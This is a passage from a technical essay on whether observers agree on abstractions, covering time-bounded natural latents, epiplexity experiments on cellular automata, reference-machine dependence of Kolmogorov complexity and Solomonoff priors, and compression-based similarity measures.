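The failure affects the natural-latent theorem itself, as well as its proof. Suppose the records of two drinks contain the same 256-bit code y, along with unrelated noise. The manufacturer computed y from a random 256-bit number s with a one-way function f, which again only rearranges the strings. One observer uses y as the latent and the other uses s. Both latents are 256 bits long, each can be combined with the noise to reproduce the records quickly, and no latent gives a shorter description. Both therefore satisfy mediation and redundancy when time limits are added to the definitions.

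The second observer can quickly compute y from s, but the first cannot compute s from y within the time limit. If reversing f takes at least 2^200 steps and the time limit is 2^60 steps, any program that turns y into s within the limit must be at least about 140 bits long. If a shorter program worked, trying every program of that length would reverse f in fewer than 2^200 steps. The logarithm of 256 is 8, so 140 bits far exceeds the slack. Without time limits, the two latents are equivalent because a search can find s from y.

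One could exclude s by requiring that a fast, short program recover the latent from each record. *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* derives a property of this kind from the lengths alone, using the step that fails here. Even with this stronger condition, the proof would need a new argument because it still has to swap the order of a record and a latent.

In a review of that post, Kosoy asked whether the theorem carries over to efficiently computable counterparts of Kolmogorov complexity that Kosoy had recently devised but, according to a footnote, not yet published. *Theoretical research of inductive reasoning building on LTA*, a funding proposal on Manifund, builds on Kosoy's recent work on "frugal compositional languages" and seeks a more informative measure of simplicity than K. Kosoy's work on these languages may be the work mentioned in the review, but no version of the natural-latent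 theorem based on it seems to have appeared.

### Epiplexity

*From Entropy to Epiplexity*, a January 2026 paper by Marc Finzi, Shikai Qiu and colleagues, instead defines the structure in data relative to an observer with a fixed computing budget. The model of the data is a program P that assigns a probability to every n-bit string. Within T steps, P must be able to calculate the probability of any given string and also to generate a random string with those probabilities.

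Let X be a random variable whose values are n-bit strings, and let P* be the program that minimises

len(P) + the average of log 1/P(X).

The first term is the length of the model, and the second is the average number of bits needed to specify the data given the model. The epiplexity S_T(X) is the length of P*, and the time-bounded entropy H_T(X) is the second term for P*. This is a two-part description like the ones for the noisy image, with a time limit and an average added. For n coin tosses, the epiplexity is a small constant and the entropy is about n bits. For a string that alternates between 0 and 1, both are small.

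Under a time limit, pseudorandom data also have the high entropy and little structure that an ordinary observer would expect. Let a generator stretch k random bits into n bits, and let δ be the largest advantage that any efficient test has in telling its output from coin tosses. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for observers limited to polynomial time, the entropy of the output is at least n − 2 − nδ, and the epiplexity is at most a constant plus nδ. With a million bits and an advantage of one in a trillion, the output has nearly a million bits of entropy for these observers and almost no structure, although its Shannon entropy is only k bits.

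The proof turns any good model into a test that distinguishes the generator's outputs from coin tosses. A fast model P can give at most 2^(n−j) strings a probability of at least 2^(−(n−j)), so n coin tosses produce one of these strings with a chance of at most 2^(−j). The generator can't produce them much more often, because a fast test could then detect the difference by checking each string's probability under P. Adding up this bound for every j shows that no fast model can save more than a bit or so on average.

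The theorem depends on the seed being random. If the seed is fixed, X can take only one value, and a program that contains the seed will predict all million bits with certainty. The epiplexity is then about k bits and the entropy is zero. The same happens for the automaton with one fixed starting pattern. If the budget covers the simulation, the best model contains the rule and the starting pattern, however long it would take anyone to find them. In a world with one history, the definition therefore still has the problem it solved for random seeds. An observer can avoid this by dividing the history into many pieces and treating them as draws from a distribution, but has to choose how to divide it.

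Finzi and colleagues also explain why they did not define epiplexity for single strings. The obvious candidate is sophistication with Kᵗ in place of K, but this is nearly zero for every string because the model can be a general-purpose interpreter that stops after t steps. Such an interpreter always halts and has a fixed length, and the rest of the description then counts as noise. Averaging over a random variable avoids this problem but requires a probability distribution, which Kolmogorov complexity was supposed to make unnecessary.

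The theory of epiplexity does not guarantee much structure either. If one-way functions exist, then some random variables provably have an epiplexity that grows at least as fast as log n. This lower bound is very modest, and the proof does not produce an example.

### Experiments with automata

Nobody can search all programs, so Finzi and colleagues trained neural networks and estimated how many bits it takes to describe the result. Their cruder method measures how much worse the network predicted each training example when the example first appeared than it would have after training, then adds up the differences. They justify this by using the chain rule to subtract one description length from another, but they acknowledge that the rule does not extend to time-bounded complexity.

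In the more rigorous method, a student network trains on examples generated by a teacher network. If the two networks make similar predictions, someone who already has the student needs few bits to reconstruct an example, so the total number of bits over the training run measures how much information the student needed from the teacher. The cruder method usually gives estimates several times larger, but the two methods mostly rank datasets in the same order.

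In the main experiment, networks were given a row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. To make each starting row, the researchers ran a random row for 1,000 steps. The networks had between one and nine layers, and the researchers measured the information in 100 million tokens of output. Rule 15 produces periodic behaviour that is easy to reverse, and the networks soon learned it, so both entropy and epiplexity were low. The networks made no progress on rule 30, so entropy was close to its maximum and epiplexity was low. Predictions for rule 54 improved slowly throughout training. Rule 54 had intermediate entropy and by far the highest epiplexity, though the rule itself is no longer than the other two.

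A second experiment is closer to searching for a hidden starting pattern. Rule 30 ran for four steps on 32 cells, and the network had to predict the result with up to five of the starting cells hidden. The networks eventually predicted as well as is possible without seeing those cells, but the computation they needed grew exponentially with the number hidden, as it would if they tried every possibility. At that rate, 992 hidden cells would require far more computation than is feasible. The epiplexity grew too, because a network that fills in missing cells has to learn more than one that only applies the rule.

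They also tested whether the order of description matters. Rule 30 is thought to be hard to reverse on a closed ring. Networks that predicted the row eight steps later reached the theoretical limit, but networks that predicted the earlier row from the later one always fell short. The failure of the chain rule would lead one to expect this gap, though the results from these particular networks do not prove that no fast method exists.

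The experiment most relevant to gliders ran rule 54 for 64 steps. Some networks predicted the final row directly, while others first wrote out intermediate rows. With small compute budgets, direct prediction gave the shorter total description, and its epiplexity at first rose with the budget. Past a certain budget, the networks that wrote out every fourth row suddenly did better, and both the total description length and the epiplexity dropped sharply. Writing out rows at longer intervals gave no advantage.

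Finzi and colleagues interpret this as a switch from learning about gliders to brute-force simulation. An observer that lacks the computation to simulate the row has to learn many kinds of glider and collision, while one that can simulate it needs only the rule. This natural interpretation fits the calculation for the short-program world, where an observer with unlimited time does not need a catalogue of patterns. However, they infer it from prediction errors and description lengths, and do not identify gliders inside the networks. They also expect, but have not proved, a similar effect in Conway's Game of Life, a two-dimensional automaton, with a gap in epiplexity that grows with the size of the board.

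### A butterfly without its starting point

The Lorenz equations are a standard example of chaos. These three simple equations govern a moving point whose path eventually traces out a butterfly shape. The Lyapunov time is the time in which small errors grow by a factor of e, about 2.7, so an observer loses about 1.44 bits of precision per Lyapunov time.

The network in this experiment received a starting position with 10 bits per coordinate and had to predict the position, also to 10 bits, after 30 Lyapunov times. Over that time, the growth of errors destroys about 43 bits of precision, far more than the starting position contained. A second network that received no starting position had nearly the same error and epiplexity, so the starting position barely helped. But the first network learned how often the point visits each part of the butterfly. A plot of 3,000 positions drawn from its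 predictions roughly matched the true distribution.

This supports Wentworth's answer to Filan about billiards better than the automata do. An observer who measured the start to 20 bits instead of 10 could track the point for only about seven more Lyapunov times. At 30 Lyapunov times, both observers could rely only on the shape of the butterfly. Better instruments make little difference over a wide range, and the shape follows from the equations, though computing it takes a lot of work. The experiment drew its starting positions uniformly from a box, but the long-run distribution depends little on that choice.

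### Observers with different budgets

Observers can agree even if their budgets differ. Translation is easy for an observer with more time, who can run the procedure that another used to find gliders, provided that both see the same rows and the procedure is known. Translation in the other direction can fail, as it did with s and y. An observer who can simulate the automaton also has little use for gliders, even after learning about them. In practice, then, observers agree only if both budgets lie in a range where the same summary is useful.

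For rule 54, that range ends where an observer has enough compute to simulate the rule step by step. Finzi and colleagues think that natural data may have a similar threshold, above which an observer could model the data by simulating physics, but that no physically possible observer could reach it. If so, every real observer of gases, animals and weather is below the threshold. This is a promising defence of natural abstraction, because limits on computation would then help explain why observers need similar concepts.

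Below the threshold, the amount of structure an observer finds seems to change slowly with its computing budget. Using typical measurements of how language models improve with size and data, Finzi and colleagues calculate that epiplexity grows roughly as the budget to the power 0.19 when budgets are small. An observer with a hundred times the budget would then extract about 2.4 times as much structure. In their calculation, epiplexity for a fixed dataset also levels off as budgets grow, unless a simpler program becomes feasible.

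That leaves room for substantial agreement but does not establish it. Two models of similar length can contain different concepts, as the models of a noisy image did, and a larger model does not necessarily contain a smaller one. These experiments measured how much each network had learned. A direct test would train networks with very different budgets on the same automaton and check whether a short, fast program could turn one network's representation of gliders into the other's.

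## Two programming languages that disagree: the choice of reference machine

Observers with the same records and computing budget may still measure program length in different languages. By the invariance theorem, the complexities they assign to the same object can differ by at most a constant. But the theorem does not limit that constant, which can be larger than anything the observers want to measure.

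### A machine with a favourite string

Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* gives an extreme example. Let U be an ordinary universal machine and let s be a string of a million coin tosses. A second machine, V, prints s when its program is the single bit 0, and runs U on p when its program is 1p. V is also universal, because any program for U works on V with a 1 in front of it. A string's complexity is at most one bit higher on V than on U, but s has a complexity of about a million bits on U and one bit on V.

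The effect on mutual information is stranger. Let s instead be the joint record of two unrelated objects, a and b, which each take 10,000 random bits to describe on U. V can print s with a 1-bit program, but it has no shortcut for printing a or b alone. The shortest program for either object is its shortest program on U with a 1 in front, which is 10,001 bits long. The mutual information between a and b on V is therefore 10,001 + 10,001 − 1 = 20,001 bits, although on U they share no information.

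That is about twice as much information as either record contains. This is possible because the rule that two strings cannot share more information than either contains holds on every universal machine only up to a constant that depends on the machine. On V this constant is about 10,000 bits, because V can print s with a short program but needs a long one to do anything else with it.

The answer is different on L, another machine with the same string s built in. Every program on L can read s while it runs, so short programs can print a, b or both.

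| | U | V | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity of a | 10,000 | 10,001 | almost 0 |
| Complexity of b | 10,000 | 10,001 | almost 0 |
| Complexity of both together | 20,000 | 1 | almost 0 |
| Mutual information | 0 | 20,001 | almost 0 |

If b were an exact copy of a, their mutual information would be 10,000 bits on U. A machine like V, built for this new pair, would still give 20,001 bits, and one like L would still give almost none, so mutual information measured on either machine doesn't distinguish copies from unrelated records.

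V looks contrived, but L describes the familiar situation of having background knowledge. The complexity of a string on L is its complexity on U given s, so L is U with s already known. Any result about background knowledge is therefore also a result about the choice of machine.

### Natural latents on two machines

A natural latent hardly changes on V, because the definition requires the machine to output each record separately and V has no shortcut for that. L can remove a latent completely. It has the 10,000-bit vodka recipe built in, so the latent for the eight shots is empty, as it was for the customer who already knew the recipe.

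Two machines can also yield unrelated latents. In the example of the random line and the point on it, if one machine has the line's slope built in and the other has its intercept, the latent is the intercept on the first machine and the slope on the second. Both latents are 1,000 bits long.

The natural-latent theorem can accommodate two machines if its error includes the cost of translating between them. Suppose the customer measures complexity on U and the bartender uses some other ordinary machine, whose programs U can run with a translator of c bits. If the bartender's latent Λ′ satisfies redundancy to within ε′ bits, the bartender's machine can compute Λ′ from any one shot with a program of about ε′ bits. U can do the same with ε′ + c bits. The short proof of the theorem then gives

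K(Λ′|Λ) ≤ ε + 2ε′ + 2c, up to logarithmic slack,

where Λ is the customer's latent and ε is its mediation error. Even if both latents are perfect, the customer's may lack up to 2c bits of the bartender's. For the machines with the slope and the intercept, c is about 1,000 bits, so the limit is 2,000 bits, twice the length of either latent. The theorem guarantees nothing in this case, and the latents do in fact have nothing in common.

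### How long is a translator?

In 1965, Kolmogorov doubted that anyone could choose a reference machine in a non-arbitrary way, but he guessed that the complexities given by reasonable machines would differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands (quoted in Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen, 2025, *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*). The complexity of the text of *War and Peace* would then be well defined for practical purposes.

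Leonid Levin wanted the difference between machines to be a few tens of bits, because complexity often appears in an exponent. In a statistical example from Bauwens and colleagues, someone produces 1,000 bits and says that they came from a fair coin. Any particular sequence has a probability of 2^(−1000), so the probability alone gives no reason for suspicion. Bauwens and colleagues multiply it by 2^C, where C is the complexity of the sequence, to allow for all the equally simple sequences that would have looked just as suspicious. If C is 960, the result is 2^(−40), or about one in a trillion. On a machine that makes the sequence 30 bits more complex, it is about one in a thousand. They see no practical hope of using a specific machine to set a standard of statistical proof for courts.

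Levin described how to build suitable machines and thought one version might reach his target. He added that reducing the difference to a few bits would require a very explicit idea of what makes a machine natural. As far as Bauwens and colleagues can tell, nobody has used his machine since.

John Tromp later calculated some actual constants. He used combinatory logic, a minimal language that builds every program out of a few basic functions, and compressed a universal program in it to 425 bits. For his machine he proved that

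K(x,y) ≤ K(x) + K(y|x*) + 1,876,

where x* is the shortest program for x. This is the easy half of the chain rule, and the short proof of the natural-latent theorem uses that half at least three times. If each use cost as much, the constants would add up to more than 5,600 bits, over half the vodka recipe.

Bauwens and colleagues recall that on computers with 32 kilobytes of memory, an interpreter for a language such as Pascal could fit into a few kilobytes. They take this as a rough indication that the constants for ordinary programming languages are between 10⁴ and 10⁵ bits. The table uses the limit of 2c bits to show how much of a latent could be missing for translators of four lengths, leaving out the logarithmic slack.

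| Shared structure | Length in bits | c = 30 | c = 300 | c = 10,000 | c = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature of a gas | 38 | all | all | all | all |
| Position and orientation of a bottle | 120 | half | all | all | all |
| Vodka recipe | 10,000 | 0.6% | 6% | all | all |
| Genome of a bacterium | 10 million | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0.2% | 2% |
| Defects on the cut face of a crystal | 30 million | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0.07% | 0.7% |

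The theorem still guarantees something about the recipe if the translator between the two languages is as short as Kolmogorov guessed, but not if it is about as long as real interpreters. For the genome and the crystal defects, the guarantee holds in both cases. With Ebtekar and Hutter's deliberately pessimistic 12 GiB translator, the theorem would guarantee nothing about any of them.

These are worst cases. Neither Pascal nor LISP has a vodka recipe built in, so their values for the recipe's complexity probably differ by much less than the length of an interpreter. Still, ordinary languages can differ in mundane ways that affect every measurement. If a language requires 500 bits of standard text at the start of each program, then K(x), K(y) and K(x,y) all rise by 500 bits, and so does the mutual information of every pair of strings, related or not.

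### Ruling out contrived machines

A rule that excludes machines like V would be better. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) calls identifying natural universal machines the most important open problem in the field, and probably also the hardest.

Solomonoff's definition of a universal machine is stricter than Kolmogorov's. Kolmogorov required only that the machine's shortest programs be nearly as short as any other machine's, whereas Solomonoff required that it be able to imitate any other machine after reading a fixed string of "translation instructions". Bauwens and colleagues prove that both requirements allow exactly the same complexity functions when programs need not be self-delimiting. Some strings can never begin a shortest program on a given machine, so they can serve as translation instructions without changing any complexity. V meets Solomonoff's requirement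 in any case.

Another proposal is to accept only machines that have short translators to and from some reference machine. But this still requires choosing the reference machine, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out.

Müller tried to identify the natural machines using only how easily machines imitate one another. V can imitate U after reading a single bit, but U needs all of s to imitate V, and one might expect contrived machines in general to be hard to imitate. To measure this, Müller considered a random walk over machines. At each step, the current machine reads a random bit, and the walk moves to the machine that behaves as the current one would after reading that bit. If one of the two bits would lead to a machine that is not universal, the walk takes the other, so from V it always moves to U. If the share of time spent at each machine settled to a fixed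 value, these shares, called a stationary distribution, could serve as weights. One could then define the probability of a string as a weighted average over all machines.

Müller proved that no stationary distribution exists for the set of all universal computers. The proof constructs a series of machines M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on. Mᵢ reads i bits and becomes U if they are all 0. Otherwise it becomes Mᵢ₊₁. The chance of leaving the series is 1/2 at the first machine, 1/4 at the second and 1/8 at the third, so a walk that starts at M₁ stays in the series forever with a probability of

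1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × … ≈ 0.29.

Such a walk never returns to M₁, so there is no stationary distribution. Müller compares the series to a computer virus because each machine mostly produces slightly altered copies of itself.

Smaller sets of machines can have a stationary distribution. In Müller's example, a certain bit pattern resets every machine in the set to one particular universal machine. The walk then keeps returning to that machine, and the shares converge. But someone has to choose the pattern and the machine. Even when a stationary distribution exists, Müller's general bounds don't guarantee that contrived machines get little weight. If U and V both belonged to the set, these bounds would allow V up to twice the weight of U.

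A further theorem explains why no set of machines stands out. If a set has a stationary distribution, applying any computable, reversible renaming to all the outputs gives another set that has one. For a box of gas, a renaming might list the velocities before the positions or use another number format. It could also swap the record of one complicated microstate with the string 0, which would give that microstate a very short program. Choosing a contrived encoding therefore has the same effect as choosing a contrived machine.

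Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the constants must fail. The argument is convincing for methods based only on what machines can compute, because those methods treat all renamings alike. It doesn't apply to a method whose encoding comes from somewhere else, such as physics.

### Small machines

Ebtekar and Hutter suggest that physics might do this. They imagine a computer as a microscopic control head that moves along very long tapes. A head that small has no room for arbitrary data, so it cannot have a million-bit string built in. The laws of nature might then determine which strings are simple.

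A counting argument supports them. If 1,000 bits are enough to specify the head, there are at most about 2^1,000 such machines, and each has fewer than 2^900,000 programs shorter than 900,000 bits. Together, they can therefore compress at most about one in 2^99,000 of the million-bit strings to less than 900,000 bits. A record of a million coin tosses is almost certainly close to incompressible on all of these machines. If physics determined the reference machine, that would suit the natural abstraction hypothesis very well, because all observers in a universe share its physics and would therefore share the machine.

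A machine whose head is too small to store a million bits can still store 38, which is enough for the temperature of a gas. A small head also doesn't guarantee short programs. A machine that requires every bit of its program to be written twice can be tiny, but it doubles the length of every description.

The tapes also have to start out blank, or someone could write s on one of them. But a brain starts with the results of evolution and learning, and a computer starts with a full disk, so both are more like L than like a small head. Physics might supply a neutral machine for measuring entropy without explaining why real observers should use it to form concepts. Ebtekar and Hutter present the idea as a hope and leave a rigorous argument to future work.

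### The machine as a prior

By the coding theorem, K(x) is within a constant of −log m(x), where m(x), the universal semimeasure, is the probability that the reference machine prints x when it reads random bits. Kolmogorov complexity therefore brings back something close to the probability distribution it was meant to replace. On V, the first random bit is 0 with probability 1/2, in which case V prints s. Otherwise V does whatever U would do with the remaining bits. V therefore gives s a weight of just over 1/2 and every other string half its weight on U. Someone who assigned s a prior probability of 1/2 and distributed the other half according to U's weights would have the same distribution.

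Solomonoff proposed predicting the next bit of a sequence by weighting all the programs that reproduce the sequence so far, with shorter programs counting more. These weights are called the Solomonoff prior. In *Law without law*, Müller (2017) cites a theorem about machines that print their output one bit at a time and need not halt. The weights from any such universal machine are a mixture of all the semimeasures that a program can approximate from below, each with a positive share. Conversely, every such mixture comes from some universal machine, as long as a program can also approximate the shares from below. Choosing a machine is therefore equivalent to choosing a prior over these semimeasures.

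The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg has used this equivalence to argue that Solomonoff's method does not justify a preference for simple hypotheses. In Sterkenburg's view, the method instead assumes that the hypotheses worth considering are those a computer can in some sense calculate. Solomonoff himself came to regard the free choice of machine as useful because it lets people put in what they already know, as they do with L.

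A defender of the probability-free approach can still reply that K(x) gives sensible values even in a world with only one history, and that the universal semimeasure is much less arbitrary than an ordinary prior. Two ordinary priors may differ without limit, and one may assign probability zero to something the other assigns probability one. For two universal machines with translators of at most c bits, the weights assigned to any string differ by at most a factor of 2^c. The probabilistic version of natural latents requires Alice and Bob to share a distribution, while the version for strings lets them differ to this limited extent. So Kolmogorov complexity still requires a weighting of possibilities, even though it doesn't require chances in the world.

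### Agreement in the long run

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) illustrates the problem with a sequence that begins with ten zeros. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones. On a machine with different basic operations, the second program can be shorter, and an observer who uses that machine will expect a one next. This is a version of Nelson Goodman's riddle about "grue", a made-up word that means green for emeralds already observed and blue for the rest. All the emeralds seen so far are both green and grue, and which description is simpler depends on the language.

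The standard reply is that the disagreement fades as data accumulate. When a Solomonoff prior predicts a deterministic, computable sequence, the number of mistakes is at most the sequence's complexity, so a change of machine adds at most a constant number of mistakes. For example, V initially assigns s a probability of more than half, but the first bit that contradicts s rules it out. From then on, V predicts almost exactly what U does.

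*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) adds that the choice of machine matters only for short sequences, and that one can lengthen a sequence by putting existing knowledge, even all of science, in front of it. This helps if the choice of machine didn't depend on that knowledge. But for any body of knowledge, however large, some version of V has a short program for that knowledge followed by a false prediction.

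Observers can also agree about predictions but have different latents. Suppose L has half of the vodka recipe built in. After enough shots, observers using U and L will make the same prediction about the next one, but the natural latent is the whole recipe on U and only the missing half on L. More shots don't change this, because the recipe stays 10,000 bits long. The difference is fairly harmless for the bar, since the observer using L combines the latent with the built-in half and pours the same drink. But the reply about prediction doesn't solve the problem for the theorem about latents, because the theorem's constant becomes negligible when the shared structure gets longer, not when there are more examples of it.

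The reply also assumes that the observer keeps receiving the relevant data. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, study AIXI, an idealised agent that uses a Solomonoff prior both to predict and to choose actions. AIXI does not explore enough to correct a bad prior, so the bias can last forever. If the prior gives enough weight to worlds in which opening a certain door is fatal, the agent will never open it and so never learn whether it is. They also consider a standard measure of an agent's intelligence, its average success over all computable environments, with more weight on simple ones. AIXI's score comes arbitrarily close to the minimum if the machine used to define the measure is unsuitable. Observers who choose where to look, as people do, may therefore keep different concepts even though passive observers would have converged.

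Neth also shows that different computable approximations to a Solomonoff prior do not always converge, however much data arrives. This matters because no observer can compute the prior itself, and the usual answer is that observers can use approximations instead. The convergence of Solomonoff priors therefore does not ensure that observers who use approximations will ever agree.

### A regulator in a deterministic world

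*The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) begins with a deterministic world and ends up using probabilities. The paper revisits an old claim from cybernetics, the study of control systems, that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Ruffini represents the world W and the regulator R as two programs that exchange symbols. In a simple case, W is a room and R is its thermostat. The regulator is good if switching it on makes the world's output easier to describe, for example by keeping the temperature nearly constant. Δ is the size of this improvement in bits. Ruffini takes "R contains a model of W" to mean that the two programs have positive mutual information, M(W:R).

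A single run cannot prove this. Ruffini describes a world that checks whether the regulator's first few outputs are all 0. If so, the world outputs only zeros. Otherwise, it outputs a long, built-in random string. A regulator that happens to start with enough zeros therefore makes the output far simpler, even though it contains almost no information about the world. The parity check is another example, because a regulator and a world can share no information until some third fact is given, and then share a great deal.

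Ruffini therefore gives each program p a prior probability of 2^(−|p|), where |p| is its length, and asks which pairs of programs probably produced the observed output. The probability of any particular pair is at most

C · 2^(M(W:R) − Δ),

where the constant C depends on the machine. If the regulator saves 1,000 bits and shares only 900 with the world, that pair has a probability of at most C · 2^(−100). Ruffini concludes that pairs with little shared information are unlikely as a group, but this needs a further argument, because there may be a great many of them.

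Ruffini calls the framework "distribution-free" because it does not assume that a random source produced the data, but it still uses 2^(−|p|) as a prior over possible worlds. M(W:R) also depends on the reference machine. If W and R were the two unrelated records built into V, the regulator would contain no model of the world when measured on U, but 20,001 bits of one when measured on V.

Ruffini needs probabilities again to infer something that the record does not contain. Many pairs of programs would have produced the same output, and only a weighting can favour some over others. Similarly, an observer in the bar can describe eight shots of vodka without a prior, but needs one to expect that the ninth will follow the same recipe.

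## Compression programs in place of Kolmogorov complexity

K cannot be computed, so researchers have long used the sizes of files compressed with programs such as gzip to estimate how much information two objects share. These programs also allow a modest test of natural abstraction, because they can serve as limited observers of different kinds. Some look for repeated phrases, while others predict each character from the ones before it. If both kinds rank the same objects as similar, the similarity is more likely to come from the objects than from the programs.

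### The normalized compression distance

Let C(x) be the size of the file x after compression, and C(xy) the size after compressing x and y as one file, with y following x. The normalized compression distance is

NCD(x,y) = (C(xy) − min{C(x), C(y)}) / max{C(x), C(y)}.

Suppose x compresses to 40 kilobytes (KB), y to 50 KB, and the two together to 60 KB. The distance is (60 − 40)/50 = 0.4, because y adds only 20 KB once the program has processed x. If the two together took 90 KB, the distance would be 1. With the 60 KB figure, the estimated mutual information is 40 + 50 − 60 = 30 KB.

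NCD is modeled on an ideal distance that uses K instead of C. Li, Chen and colleagues (2004) proved in *The similarity metric* that if two strings are close by any measure from a very broad class, which includes all the computable ones, they are also close by the ideal distance, up to a small error. For the two carpets woven from one design, the ideal distance is (27,000 − 23,000)/24,000, or about 0.17.

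The ideal distance measures how much two objects share, but not whether they have a natural latent. It is 0.5 for the random line and the point on it, which have no natural latent, and also for the two overlapping strings, which have one.

### Differences between upper bounds

C(x) is an upper bound on K(x), up to a constant for the decompression program. Li and colleagues stress that nobody can determine how far C(x) is above K(x). For example, a program of perhaps 10,000 bits can print the first 10²³ bits of π, but no standard compressor would shorten those bits significantly.

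The estimate of mutual information adds two upper bounds and subtracts a third, so it can be too high or too low. For example, it is too high for two copies of the first 10 KB of π. A typical compressor can't shorten the first copy but recognises the second as a repetition, which gives an estimate of about 10 + 10 − 10 = 10 KB. Their actual mutual information is no more than the length of a program that prints the digits, which would be about 1.25 KB for a 10,000-bit program.

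The estimate can also be far too low. For example, gzip looks for repetitions only within the last 32 KB, so if a 100 KB file of random bytes is joined to a copy of itself, gzip can't match the second copy to the first. The joint file takes 200 KB, so the estimate is 100 + 100 − 200 = 0 and the distance is 1, as for unrelated files. *Normalized Information Distance* (2008) gives the limit on usable length as 32 KB for gzip and 450 KB for bzip2, with no limit for PPMZ. Cebrián Ramos, Alfonseca and Ortega de la Puente examined these three programs in *Common Pitfalls Using the Normalized Compression Distance* (2005) and found that the distance between a file and itself can be far from zero when the files don't fit the window.

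Better compression does not necessarily give a better estimate. In this invented example, all sizes are in kilobytes.

| | x | y | Both together | Shared information | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True complexities | 30 | 30 | 50 | 10 | 0.67 |
| Compressor 1 | 40 | 40 | 70 | 10 | 0.75 |
| Compressor 2 | 38 | 38 | 52 | 24 | 0.37 |
| Compressor 3 | 31 | 31 | 60 | 2 | 0.94 |

Compressors 2 and 3 produce smaller files than compressor 1 in every case, but one greatly overestimates the shared information and the other misses most of it. Compressor 1 gets the right answer only because its errors cancel. In *Clustering by Compression* (2005), Cilibrasi and Vitanyi recognised that better compression could move the distance away from its ideal value, though they did not notice this in their experiments.

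Nobody can compute the quantities in the first row of the table exactly. A program can approach K from above, but *Compression-based Similarity* (2011) cites a proof that no program can steadily approach the ideal distance from either side, or do so for any other quantity within a computable margin of it. Because the ideal distance can't be computed, Ferragina, Giancarlo and colleagues call the approach "a methodology rather than a formula" in *Compression-based classification of biological sequences and structures via the Universal Similarity Metric* (2007).

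### Genomes, languages and music

Li and colleagues tested the method on 20 mammals' complete mitochondrial genomes, each about 18,000 bases long. Biologists disagreed about which two were most closely related among primates, rodents, and ferungulates (which include cats, horses, and whales). The tree built with GenCompress, a compressor designed for DNA, grouped primates with ferungulates, as most biologists then did. A tree based on how often short blocks of bases occur made little sense.

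Cilibrasi and Vitanyi report that repeating the experiment with gzip, bzip2 and PPMZ gave the same result each time. They then used PPMZ on 24 species and got the same grouping, with marsupials next to egg-laying mammals. Later studies of nuclear genes have mostly put primates with rodents, and marsupials with placental mammals. If those studies are right, the compressors' matching results reflect a resemblance in mitochondrial DNA that does not follow ancestry.

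*Information Distance* (2012) concludes that "for genomics gzip is no good", although it works well for books. With PPMZ, the distance from a mitochondrial genome to itself was between 0.002 and 0.006, but with gzip it was between 0.5 and 1. Most distances between different species were between 0.9 and 1 with PPMZ, so gzip could place a genome almost as far from itself as from another species.

Li and colleagues used gzip to build a tree of 52 languages from translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The tree recovered the main families, such as Slavic, Celtic and Germanic, but placed English and Maltese among the Romance languages. Both have borrowed many words from Romance languages, and the Declaration's formal English is especially full of them, so the tree reflects a real resemblance in vocabulary rather than the common descent that historians of languages look for.

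Cilibrasi and Vitanyi got a similar result when they used bzip2 to group works by five Russian authors. The works grouped perfectly by author in the original Russian, but partly by translator in English. They also tested 12 classical, 12 jazz and 12 rock pieces, and ten of each genre ended up in the expected part of the tree. Two of the four pieces from Bach's *Well-Tempered Clavier* landed away from the others, even with other compressors. The separation seems to reflect something in the pieces, though nobody identified what.

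These results also depended on how people prepared the files. For the music, Cilibrasi and Vitanyi started from MIDI files, which list notes instead of recording sound. They removed the tempo changes and instruments and wrote each note relative to the most common note in its track, so that transposing a tune would not hide its similarity to the original. *On Normalized Compression Distance and Large Malware* (2015) points out that MIDI files are also much smaller than the more common MP3s.

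Cilibrasi and Vitanyi warn that comparing texts by one author will fail if some use Unicode and others an 8-bit encoding. A short program converts one encoding into the other, so the difference hardly affects K. Someone using a real compressor has to choose an encoding in which the relevant patterns appear as repetitions.

### Coffee and cream

*Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette, 2014) uses compressed file size to measure the structure in a single object, a simulated cup of coffee. The cup is a square grid that starts with cream in the top half and coffee in the bottom. In the interacting version, each step swaps one neighbouring pair of cream and coffee particles. In the non-interacting version, any number of cream particles can share a cell, and each moves to a random neighbouring cell at every step.

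Aaronson and colleagues used the gzip size of the full grid to estimate entropy. They also wanted a measure that would be low for separate layers and for an even mixture, but high for the swirls in between. For this second measure, they replaced each cell with the average over a square around it, rounded the averages to three levels (mostly coffee, mixed and mostly cream), and compressed the resulting picture.

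In both versions, the estimated entropy rose as the liquids mixed, while the size of the compressed picture rose and then fell. The peak size grew in proportion to the width of the grid, and the time to reach it grew with the number of cells.

The rise in the non-interacting version was an artefact of the rounding. Where the average shade changes smoothly from top to bottom, some row must lie on the border between two levels. Tiny random differences push its cells to one side or the other, and gzip has to record which side each cell is on. Aaronson and colleagues therefore switched to seven levels and changed any cell within one level of its row's most common value to that value. This flattened the curve for the non-interacting version but preserved the interacting version's rise and fall.

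They also have a proof for the non-interacting version. If the averaging squares are large enough, then with high probability a correction of at most one level per square gives a picture with a complexity of at most

log n + log t, up to a constant,

where n is the width of the grid and t is the number of steps. This is because a program can calculate the expected shade of every row from n and t. For the interacting version they have no such proof in either direction. gzip gives only an upper bound, so the peak could mean that the picture is complex or that gzip is missing a shorter description.

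Several compression programs gave similar curves for the interacting version, but this agreement can't rule out a rounding artefact, because all the programs compress the same rounded picture. Aaronson and colleagues also tried estimating structure from the size of a compressor's codebook, without any averaging. The results were noisy and showed no clear trend.

They defend averaging over nearby cells by pointing out that the particles influence each other locally, which is a good physical reason. But the correction also relies on knowing that the cup started with horizontal layers, and an observer who did not know this might flatten the wrong pattern.

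### Comparing compressors

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared four compressors on 120 pairs of language models, using text the models wrote in response to the same 15 open-ended prompts. gzip and LZMA replace repeated phrases with references to earlier copies. PPMd and context tree weighting (CTW) predict each byte from the preceding ones and use fewer bits for the bytes they predict well.

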